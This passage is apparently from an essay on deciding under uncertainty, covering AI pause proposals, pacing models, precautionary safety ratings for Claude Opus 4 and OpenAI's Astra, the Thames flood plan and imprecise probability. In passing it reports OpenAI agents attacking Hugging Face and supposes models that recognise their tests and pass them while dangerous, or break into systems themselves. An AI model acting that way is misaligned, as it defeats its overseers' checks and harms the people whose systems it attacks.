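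This is the main idea behind Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem. Because the firm tolerates more risk than society does, anything that makes it hold back would also have persuaded the regulator. Anything more the firm knows can therefore only help, and no other system of taxes, subsidies and limits has a better worst case than the adaptive speed limit across everything the firm might know or want. According to their second theorem, when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon, because she could never later find an alternative that was at least as good in every case and better in some.

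The guarantee applies to society's expected result, so it doesn't rule out a disaster. It also depends on conditions that a real regulator may lack. She must know how large the benefits and harms could be and how quickly she will learn, and she must be able to enforce the limit perfectly. There must also be only one firm, with no foreign rival that could ignore the rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open what the limit should be for AI and who should set it.

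Their conclusion depends on time. In an earlier model, from *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), the firm learns only by developing the technology further. The policy with the best guarantee in that model includes a fixed maximum on total development, and approaching the maximum more slowly would not help anyone learn more.

Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the best-known call for an AI pause, a 2023 open letter, premature in hindsight. The letter asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They argue that the stronger systems that followed did no significant harm and that people learned a great deal from them. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A good outcome also doesn't prove that the risk was worth taking, although it is fair evidence that people would have learned much less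 if companies had paused in 2023.

### Proposals to slow AI development

In late July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies (over 1,300, according to the think tank IFP) signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow automated AI research. Having those means ready would shorten the lead time in the timing condition. A government that already has inspectors, measurements and an agreement with other countries can start a pause much later and still be in time.

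Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a broader case in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As the economist Li Gan (2026) summarises it in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, slower progress could allow a year or two for alignment research, testing, and learning what happens inside the models. Amodei also thinks today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If so, researchers might learn faster during a pause.

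*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August, has the most detailed options. The group describes the paper as tentative and spent less than a week on the options.

| Option | Example | A difficulty the group mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models | Companies could stockpile training data for later, and people would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently |
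| Minimum shares of computing power | 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes while models are still less capable |
| Only older models may help with AI research | Models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors have to recognise when a model is doing AI research |
| Maximum risk | Less than a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month | The limit depends on outside assessors' subjective estimates |

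The group sees the pause as a stopgap until one of the other rules is ready, and the limit on risk as the best rule in theory. It acknowledges that a limit of 1 per cent a month still allows an enormous risk. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. But the group thinks that AI takeover is quite likely if development continues at full speed, and that even a 1 per cent limit might be extremely difficult to meet while AI is changing so rapidly.

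Assessors would have to estimate this risk in advance, because nobody can learn from an irreversible catastrophe afterwards. So they would be enforcing a limit on a quantity that evidence hasn't settled. The group expects companies to press assessors for lower estimates.

### Limiting both danger and delay

A government that slows its own companies may want to promise that the risk of catastrophe will stay below a monthly limit, and that development won't slow so much that a rival overtakes it. Gan's paper is about when the government can keep both promises.

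His model covers the period from an Automated Coder, which does all of a company's software engineering, to an AI that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task. Throughout it, a company divides a growing supply of computing power between serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. The danger in any month is

(danger of running the current model + danger per step forward × speed) × e^(−S),

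where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Raising S by ln 2, or about 0.69, halves the danger. Slower development leaves the total danger from the steps unchanged but gives each model longer to do damage, so going slowly helps only if S grows enough in the meantime.

Gan takes several figures for his numerical scenario from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leaders stopped, so no level of ability may arrive more than 12 months late. Gan limits the danger to about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies, or 4.92 per cent a month for all three together.

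Without any safety knowledge, merely running the final models would carry a danger of 2.82 a month, a rate at which catastrophe would follow after about 11 days on average. This is 57 times the limit. The companies therefore need S to reach ln 57, which is about 4.05. If they put all their computing power into safety research, S grows by 0.236 a month, so reaching 4.05 takes

4.05 / 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months.

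They have 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay. But nobody knows how productive safety research is. If it is only a times as productive as the scenario assumes, the research takes 17.2/a months, which is more than 30 when a is below 0.57. In that case no policy can keep both promises, and the government has to accept more danger or more delay, or find a way to make the final models safer from the start.

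Productivity above 0.57 isn't necessarily enough, because the companies can't develop better models while using all their computers for safety research. Gan therefore works out a feasible plan in which the companies do only safety research for a year, then follow their original 18-month development path a year late. Their computing power has quadrupled by then, so development takes only an eighth of it at each stage instead of half, and they use the rest for safety.

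The plan fulfils both promises if productivity is at least 0.69. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan has not found a plan that works or proved that none exists. At 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent in the full-speed scenario. But customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years.

These figures follow from the AI Futures Project's judgments and Gan's own assumptions, not from measurements. Gan derives his standard figure for the productivity of safety research from the group's guess that good regulation could reduce the risk from 75 to about 40 per cent. He represents that regulation as a 12-month pause and calculates that, for the pause to have this effect, a month of ordinary safety research must remove 8.3 per cent of all later danger. The 8 per cent risk is therefore not independent evidence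 that slowing down works, because the calculation assumes that it does.

The threshold of 0.57 is less sensitive to the group's pessimism. Gan gets the same threshold when the full-speed risk is 25, 10 or 5 per cent, as long as the monthly limit falls in proportion. The feasible plan is more fragile because it assumes that everything learned from the first model still protects the last one, an assumption Marks and Yudkowsky disagree about. If half of that knowledge stopped applying along the way, safety research would have to be more productive than in the scenario for the plan to work.

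The government must write its rules before it knows how productive safety research will be, so this is another question with a deadline. If early evidence ruled out any productivity below the scenario's value, a plan with only 7.5 months of pure safety research would keep both promises, and customers would lose about 4 per cent over five years instead of 13. But it is very hard to measure this productivity in units of danger avoided when the danger has never occurred.

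A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), considers moving computing power from customers to safety research while development continues on schedule. If the risk of catastrophe again starts at 75 per cent, moving the computing power mostly early in the period reduces it to 51 per cent. Customers lose 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received during the period. A government that feared its rivals might start with this measure, although a 51 per cent risk would still be a very poor result.

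### Pausing early or late

If a government can afford only one year of delay, it has to decide when to use it. For a short pause after which development continues exactly as before, Gan calculates the benefit of each month as

m × A − w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A the total danger still to come, and w the danger of running the present model for another month. At the start of his scenario this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. Near the end, the present model is already very dangerous and there is little left to protect. After 15.9 months, another month of pause does more harm than good.

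This favours an early pause. A year-long pause at the start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety, would reduce the risk from 75 to 15 per cent. Gan then assumes that, as models improve, safety research becomes three times as productive but half of the earlier knowledge stops applying. Under these assumptions, the best time to begin the pause is after about nine months, but the advantage is small, with a risk of 27 per cent compared with 30 for an immediate pause.

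In Gan's model, even a pause in which nobody learns anything can reduce the danger. If computing power keeps growing during the pause, companies later pass through the most dangerous stages more quickly. A year's pause at the start then lowers the risk by almost 5 percentage points, while one that begins after about 13 months raises it. The model assumes that a step forward is no more dangerous when companies take it quickly. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, worries that computing power left idle during an international pause could lead to a very fast takeoff afterwards.

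The group also thinks extra time is more valuable when models are very capable, because moving too fast is most dangerous then and the models can do more of the alignment research. Nick Bostrom (2026) reaches a similar view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Before AGI exists, researchers work with weaker systems and make moderate progress. Once they have AGI, they can run it in confinement, look for ways it fails and use it to help with the research. He expects weeks or months of very rapid progress at that stage, then about a year of fast progress, then a slowdown as the tractable problems run out. In many of the cases he considers, the best strategy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it.

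Bostrom also compares fixed pauses with a policy that depends on test results. In his model, a system with probability r of causing a catastrophe fails each test with the same probability r. A pass is strong evidence against a very high risk but does little to distinguish one moderate risk from another. When the alternatives are 10 and 80 per cent, one pass multiplies the odds of the lower risk by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. When they are 10 and 20 per cent, ten passes in a row multiply them by only about 3.2. Even with such weak tests, he finds it better to release the system sooner after passes and later after failures than to fix a date beforehand. The tests have value only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

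A late pause works only if people can safely keep an AGI while they study it. In Bostrom's model, the danger from the AGI itself begins at its release, although he considers that other advanced systems might make the world more dangerous in the meantime. In Gan's model, a system is dangerous as soon as it is running, so a pause can come too late. A system that recognised its tests might also keep passing them even if it were dangerous. The strongest reason for a late pause is that only the real system can provide the evidence, but this also makes it hard to know in advance when to stop.

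### The cost of waiting

Bostrom gives the most forceful argument against a long delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to a risky operation for a fatal illness. If people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 after a success, an immediate launch with a probability x of killing everyone increases life expectancy when

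(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success would add only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk is 33 per cent.

That compares launching now with never launching. If people can also wait, they should keep waiting for as long as the gain in safety outweighs the deaths in the meantime. In a simplified version of Bostrom's model, each person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in any year and the only aim is to survive until a successful launch. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 per cent and halves every year, the best delay is about two and a half years. If the risk falls by 90 per cent a year, it is 15 months. If the risk falls by 5 per cent a year, waiting would lead to more deaths than it prevents, so people should launch at once. If the risk starts at 95 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the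 best delay is about 21 years.

Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive. If future generations matter too, a catastrophe does vastly more harm, while a delay does about the same. In 2003 he showed that, on this wider view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that the paper leaves out factors needed for an overall judgment. The mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads it as an argument for rushing ahead, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. For anyone who gives future people much weight, the 97 per cent figure is no guide to policy. The smaller point, that waiting has to reduce the risk fast enough to justify the harm from delay, applies on either view.

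The other main objection concerns rival countries. *Radical Optionality* warns that strict rules may drive AI development to countries with less oversight, besides delaying its benefits. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to imitate and less advanced algorithms to steal. It recommends starting with domestic rules and extending them to other countries as early as possible.

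OpenAI argues in its blueprint for a federal framework that democratic governments, not any one company, should decide the pace of AI. But a single government can't control the pace alone if it has a close rival. If the rival would catch up in a year, an 18-month pause postpones the government's deadline by at most 12 months. After that, the rival decides whether to go further, and it may have learned nothing from the pause.

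## Choosing before the answer comes

A government that can't gain enough time still has to decide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the *evidence dilemma*. AI systems improve from month to month, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about the systems' effects on society, and major laws usually take years to draft and introduce. Policymakers who act too early may entrench useless or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime.

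### When a choice doesn't need the answer

Officials sometimes face this dilemma only because they are trying to learn more than the decision requires. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and prevents a loss of 1,000 if a danger is real. If p is the probability that it is real, the safeguard is worthwhile when

p × 1,000 > 10,

which means any probability above 1 per cent. One expert may put the probability at 5 per cent and another at 60, but both should want the safeguard. Evidence that showed which of them was right would not change the decision.

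The threshold is higher if the safeguard is unreliable or does damage itself. If it works only half the time, the threshold is 2 per cent. If it always works but also blocks useful activity worth 50 whenever the danger isn't real, the threshold is about 5.7 per cent.

A low threshold leads to many false alarms. When the probability of danger is 5 per cent, the safeguard will turn out to be unnecessary 19 times in 20. Using it still saves 40 on average, so a long list of unnecessary precautions doesn't show that the policy was wrong.

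If people can remove the safeguard later, they may not even need to know how long the answer will take. Say that the safeguard costs 2 a month and that a real danger has a 2.5 per cent chance of causing the loss of 1,000 in any month. Keeping the safeguard until the answer arrives is worthwhile if

p × 0.025 × 1,000 > 2,

or when p is above 8 per cent. Each extra month of waiting adds about the same cost and the same expected saving, so T doesn't appear in the condition. It would matter if the safeguard were expensive to set up, because a short wait might not justify the expense. A temporary measure may also prove hard to remove, which is the entrenchment that Bengio and colleagues warn about.

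### Precautionary ratings

AI companies have already had to decide on safeguards before they knew whether a model was dangerous enough to need them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Its policy required these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 could give that much help.

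Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company had judged its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold not to need ASL-3 protections, although that model had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of these tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic could therefore no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, though it did rule out the need for the next level.

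Waiting would not have helped much. The results of the laboratory trial with novices, which included Opus 4, came out nine months after the release and were too imprecise to settle the question. Anthropic explains in *Activating ASL-3 protections* that acting early let it test and refine the protections before it needed them. It also reserved the right to remove them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

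OpenAI made a similar decision about Astra in August 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, since it could do damage before anyone outside the company uses it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

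On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level. The company had expert opinions and a few days of internal test results. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the preliminary evidence and the attack on Hugging Face together made work on safeguards more urgent.

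In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating 25 days after the first announcement. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also wrote an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a particular file.

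| | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Astra, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company knew | The model did better than its predecessor on tasks related to weapons | The model did very well in the first few days of cyber tests |
| Cost if the precaution was unnecessary | The filters block some legitimate questions and use extra computing power | Development and release take longer, and safeguards interrupt legitimate work |
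| Cost of omitting it if it was necessary | A novice gets help with a weapon, or a thief copies the model and removes its safeguards | An attacker, or the model itself, breaks into well-protected systems |
| Status of the rating | Undetermined at release | Confirmed on 1 September |

The drawbacks of unnecessary safeguards can include some loss of safety. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to stop some defensive cybersecurity work, so a few flaws may stay unfixed longer because a defender couldn't use the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

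In both cases the company assessed its own model and decided which protections were sufficient. OpenAI's August decision was reasonable because a few weeks of delay would have done far less harm than developing such a model under weak controls. That would have been true even if the result had been negative, so the confirmation doesn't prove the decision was right.

A precautionary rating can also make a company's other obligations less clear. In a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one commenter asked how Anthropic distinguishes a model that has reached ASL-3 from one it only treats as if it had, and wondered whether this distinction meant the company had technically kept an earlier commitment. If some duties begin only once the rating is definite, a company can postpone them by leaving the question open.

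### Hedging

People can also choose an option that does fairly well whichever answer turns out to be right. Imagine a town that needs a sea wall and doesn't know whether the sea will rise fast. A high wall costs 100 now. A low wall costs 40, but raising it later would cost another 90. With stronger foundations, the low wall costs 50 and raising it costs only 50 more. If the sea rises fast with probability p, the expected costs are

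high wall: 100; ordinary low wall: 40 + 90p; low wall with strong foundations: 50 + 50p.

The strong foundations are the cheapest choice whenever p is between 25 and 100 per cent, so the town doesn't need a precise estimate of p if it is confident that p is above 25 per cent. But the foundations are of little use unless the town can raise the wall in time once it knows that the sea is rising fast.

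Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, recommend this sort of design for the Thames, including barriers that engineers can modify later and foundations that can carry higher walls. They wrote while the Environment Agency was preparing its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which covers the rest of the century.

### The Thames plan

The plan sets out several possible sequences of works and specifies which observations should lead the agency to start each step or switch to another sequence. According to Canada in Changing Climate's *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise*, the plan doesn't fix a single schedule because the agency couldn't predict extreme water levels decades ahead, and mistakes would be expensive and hard to reverse.

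For each *indicator*, such as sea level, the planners choose a threshold at which the defences will no longer be good enough. They decide what to do at that point and estimate how long it will take to plan and build. They can then calculate the latest date for starting, which Ramsbottom and Reeder call the *decision point*. If the indicator rises steadily,

decision point = (threshold − present level) / yearly rise − lead time.

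Suppose the sea can rise another 30 centimetres before a barrier becomes inadequate, and replacing the barrier takes 25 years. If the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, planners have to decide on the replacement by year 35. If it rises by 10 millimetres a year, they have to decide by year 5. Ramsbottom and Reeder advise planners to allow for this uncertainty by setting the decision point earlier than the best estimate suggests.

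GIZ's *Climate Change Adaptation and Risk Management Case Studies* (2024) puts the lead time for a major change to the Thames defences at 20 to 30 years. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the sea at Southend rose by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, compared with an average of 1.4 since 1911. At the more recent rate, it would rise about another 11 centimetres during a 30-year project. If the agency waited to start until the existing defences were inadequate, London would have too little protection until the project was finished.

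| What the agency watches | What makes the present defences inadequate | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm tides downstream of the barrier | They become too high for the walls | Raise the walls by about 30 to 60 cm | 2040 |
| Closures of the Thames Barrier | They would average more than 50 a year | Raise some upstream walls by about 50 cm | 2050 |
| Storm tides at the barrier | They exceed what the barrier can hold back | Upgrade or replace the barrier | 2070, with a choice by 2040 |
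| Closures later in the century and beyond | The barrier would have to close very frequently, eventually perhaps on every high tide | Have a barrier with two sets of gates, and locks for ships | 2120 |

The number of closures matters because the agency can't do the barrier's regular maintenance while it is closed. Higher walls upstream would let the agency leave the barrier open during higher tides. The agency has moved the deadline for these walls from 2065 to 2050. The required heights stay the same when the deadlines move, so landowners can design a new wall without knowing exactly when they will need it. Officials review the indicators every five years and update the whole plan every ten, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*.

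The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the barrier itself. The agency could upgrade it, or store flood water on nearby marshes and upgrade it later. It could also add a second set of gates and locks. The other four options are to build a new barrier at Long Reach or Gravesend Reach, with either one set of gates or two sets and locks.

The plan originally favoured two options, but the Environment Agency now finds their costs and benefits much closer to those of the others. It will reassess all the options by 2030. Waiting lets the agency use another decade or more of evidence, but until it chooses an option, it needs rights to the land for every one of them, in an area where demand for land is very high.

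Some indicators are much easier to interpret than others. Scientists can see that the sea at Southend is rising faster than it used to. Recent records also show higher river flows, but flows naturally vary so much that the agency couldn't tell in 2021 whether the increase was lasting or due to chance. A plan that relied on river flows alone might therefore trigger construction because of a few wet years, or trigger it too late.

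### If-then commitments for AI

Holden Karnofsky recommended similar plans for AI in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under these plans, if a model has a specified dangerous ability, its developer must have specified safeguards in place or delay development or release until it does. People who disagree about when a model will acquire the ability, or whether one ever will, can still agree in advance on what to do if it happens.

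Anthropic's and OpenAI's ratings come from policies of this type. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025. The policies differ in where they set thresholds, how often the company tests its models, and how large a margin it leaves between the level that triggers action and the dangerous level.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to center on published roadmaps for safety work and reports on risk. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

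A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But the exception applies when competitors are close, which is also when a company has the strongest reason to cut corners. The company must now estimate its lead as well as its model's abilities. The Environment Agency has no competitor that gains by building a worse barrier, so its plan doesn't need such an exception.

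### Triggers that can't be measured in time

A trigger has to be far enough below the dangerous level for people to finish the response before the danger arrives. If an ability doubles every d months, safeguards take L months to introduce, and up to g months pass between a model reaching the trigger and the company finding out, the highest safe trigger is

dangerous level / 2^((L + g)/d).

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months. A company tests its models every four months, each round of testing takes two months, and new safeguards take six. Up to 12 months, or three doublings, can therefore pass between a model reaching the trigger and the safeguards being ready, so the company should set the trigger at 20 hours. If the doubling time then falls to three months, models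 will go from 20 to 160 hours in nine months and the safeguards may be three months late.

Anthropic reported that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold, so detection may be slowest when it matters most. Part of the reason is that smaller differences take more attempts to detect. If the threshold is success on half of a set of tasks and a model's true success rate is 70 per cent, about 20 attempts are enough to make the margin of error smaller than the difference. At a true rate of 55 per cent, it takes about 380 attempts, and at 51 per cent about 9,600. If each attempt requires a novice to work for weeks in a laboratory, only the 20-attempt test is easy to run.

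A trigger can also measure the wrong thing. Some rules apply to models trained with more than a given amount of computing power. As Bengio and colleagues point out, developers have since learned to improve results by giving a model more computing power when it answers. A model below the limit may therefore be more capable than regulators expected. Frequent testing may also fail to reveal a model's dangerous abilities if the model recognises that it is being tested.

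Companies can deal with slow measurement by changing what counts as a trigger. Anthropic's policy at the time of Opus 4 required stricter protections unless the company had shown that a model was far enough below the threshold. Delays in testing then lead to more caution. But as models improve and older tests become too easy, a company may never again be able to rule out danger. The trigger then stops distinguishing one model from another, and the extra protections become permanent without anyone deciding they should be.

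### When the probability itself is vague

The safeguard that costs 10 is worthwhile at any probability of danger above 1 per cent. Sometimes, though, the evidence only narrows the probability to between 0.5 and 20 per cent. At 0.5 per cent the safeguard loses 5 on average, and at 20 per cent it gains 190, so the threshold doesn't determine whether to adopt it.

Philosophers call a range of this kind an *imprecise probability*. The decision-maker may have no better reason to pick the middle of the range than any other point. Under one rule, called *maximality*, an option is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. By this rule, she may either introduce the safeguard or leave it out. A more cautious rule compares the options by their worst expected results. With the safeguard she loses 10 whatever happens, but without it her expected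 loss could be 200, so under this rule she should introduce it.

Andreas Mogensen applies maximality to charity in *Maximal Cluelessness*. If someone cares about the whole future and admits how little she knows about the indirect effects of her donations, the rule may not require her to prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants the wishes of seriously ill children. In Hilary Greaves's terms, she is clueless about which donation is better overall.

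Anthony DiGiovanni argues in a 2025 series of posts, beginning with *The Challenge of Unawareness for Impartial Altruist Action Guidance*, that this problem is widespread. His reason is *unawareness*, which means that people have never thought of many possible consequences of their actions and have only a rough idea of others. They can't give precise probabilities to outcomes they haven't imagined, so the ranges become wide and most comparisons of overall consequences have no clear answer.

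DiGiovanni's standard requires an option to have a higher expected value under every reasonable assignment of probabilities. The forum essay *From Cluelessness to Clarity* objects that this is too strict because one option has to come out ahead in every scenario, but the standard doesn't require that. The safeguard, for example, would not be better in a scenario where the danger isn't real, but it has a higher expected value at every probability of danger from 5 to 60 per cent.

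The essay proposes comparing worst cases instead, and applies this to pausing AI. Without a pause, developers may release a misaligned system before anyone notices the fault. If careful developers pause, reckless ones may release such a system anyway, and the careful ones may later release their accumulated work all at once. The essay finds the two worst cases about equally bad, so the cautious rule that settled the safeguard case doesn't show whether to pause.

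### Whether timing helps the clueless

A clueless person may be unable to tell which questions to investigate and which to stop waiting on, because her estimates of T and D can be as vague as any others. The planner whose project has an 80 per cent chance of success, for example, should wait only if the answer is more likely than not to arrive before the window closes. If her estimates of the average evidence time run from 2 to 20 years, and those of the average window from 5 to 10, the chance of an answer in time could be anywhere from 20 to 83 per cent. Because that range extends to both sides of 50 per cent, she is as clueless about whether to wait as she would be about whether to act.

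Research also has effects that nobody can foresee. Some of these cancel in expectation, such as the effects of who happens to meet at a conference. But a study of AI safety may help companies build more capable models, or make them confident enough to release a dangerous one. The decision to fund such a study is therefore complex in Greaves's sense, like the decision to distribute bednets. DiGiovanni's argument applies here too, since doing more research also has consequences that nobody has imagined.

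Even free evidence that arrives in time may not help. Good's theorem guarantees that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision, but it assumes precise probabilities. In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016), Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele show that this guarantee fails for imprecise probabilities under the most plausible decision rules.

For example, someone offers a woman a bet that costs 40 and pays 100 if a fair coin landed heads, so her expected profit is 10. She also has a theory, unrelated to the coin, whose probability she can only place between 10 and 90 per cent. Before she decides whether to bet, a friend who knows everything offers to tell her whether the coin and the theory "match", meaning that the coin landed heads and the theory is true, or the coin landed tails and the theory is false.

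If the friend says they match, the coin landed heads only if the theory is true, so the probability of heads is now also between 10 and 90 per cent. If he says they don't match, the coin landed heads only if the theory is false, which gives the same range. Either way, the expected value of the bet is now between −30 and 50. If she follows the cautious rule, she will refuse a bet she would have accepted without the information. Knowing this in advance, she should be willing to pay up to 10 not to hear the answer.

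Maximality gives a less strange result. She may accept or refuse the bet after hearing the answer, so she may avoid the information but doesn't have to. Bradley and Steele prefer rules with this feature. Their argument removes the guarantee that a clueless person will choose better after learning more, but it doesn't show that evidence usually makes people with imprecise credences worse off. In the example, the harm arises because the friend's answer ties the coin to something she knows almost nothing about.

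The best reason to sort questions by timing is that timing is sometimes much easier to judge than outcomes. In the bednet example, the estimate was that observing the long-run effects would take two centuries. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, the answer would come too late for the decision about this year's nets. Similarly, Kalra and Paddock could calculate how long a road test would take without knowing how safe self-driving cars were.

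In other cases, people can act sensibly without estimating T. The temporary safeguard, for example, was worthwhile at any probability above 8 per cent. The clueless person can't use that calculation if her range of probabilities includes 8 per cent, but she doesn't need a precise idea of how long the answer will take.

Knowing that an answer will be late doesn't show which option is better, and DiGiovanni would say that a donor to a bednet charity still has no grounds for comparing the overall consequences. But the donor can rule out holding back this year's nets until researchers know the long-run effects. Holding them back would also change the size of the population for decades, with effects just as hard to foresee, and children who could have slept under the nets would catch malaria in the meantime.
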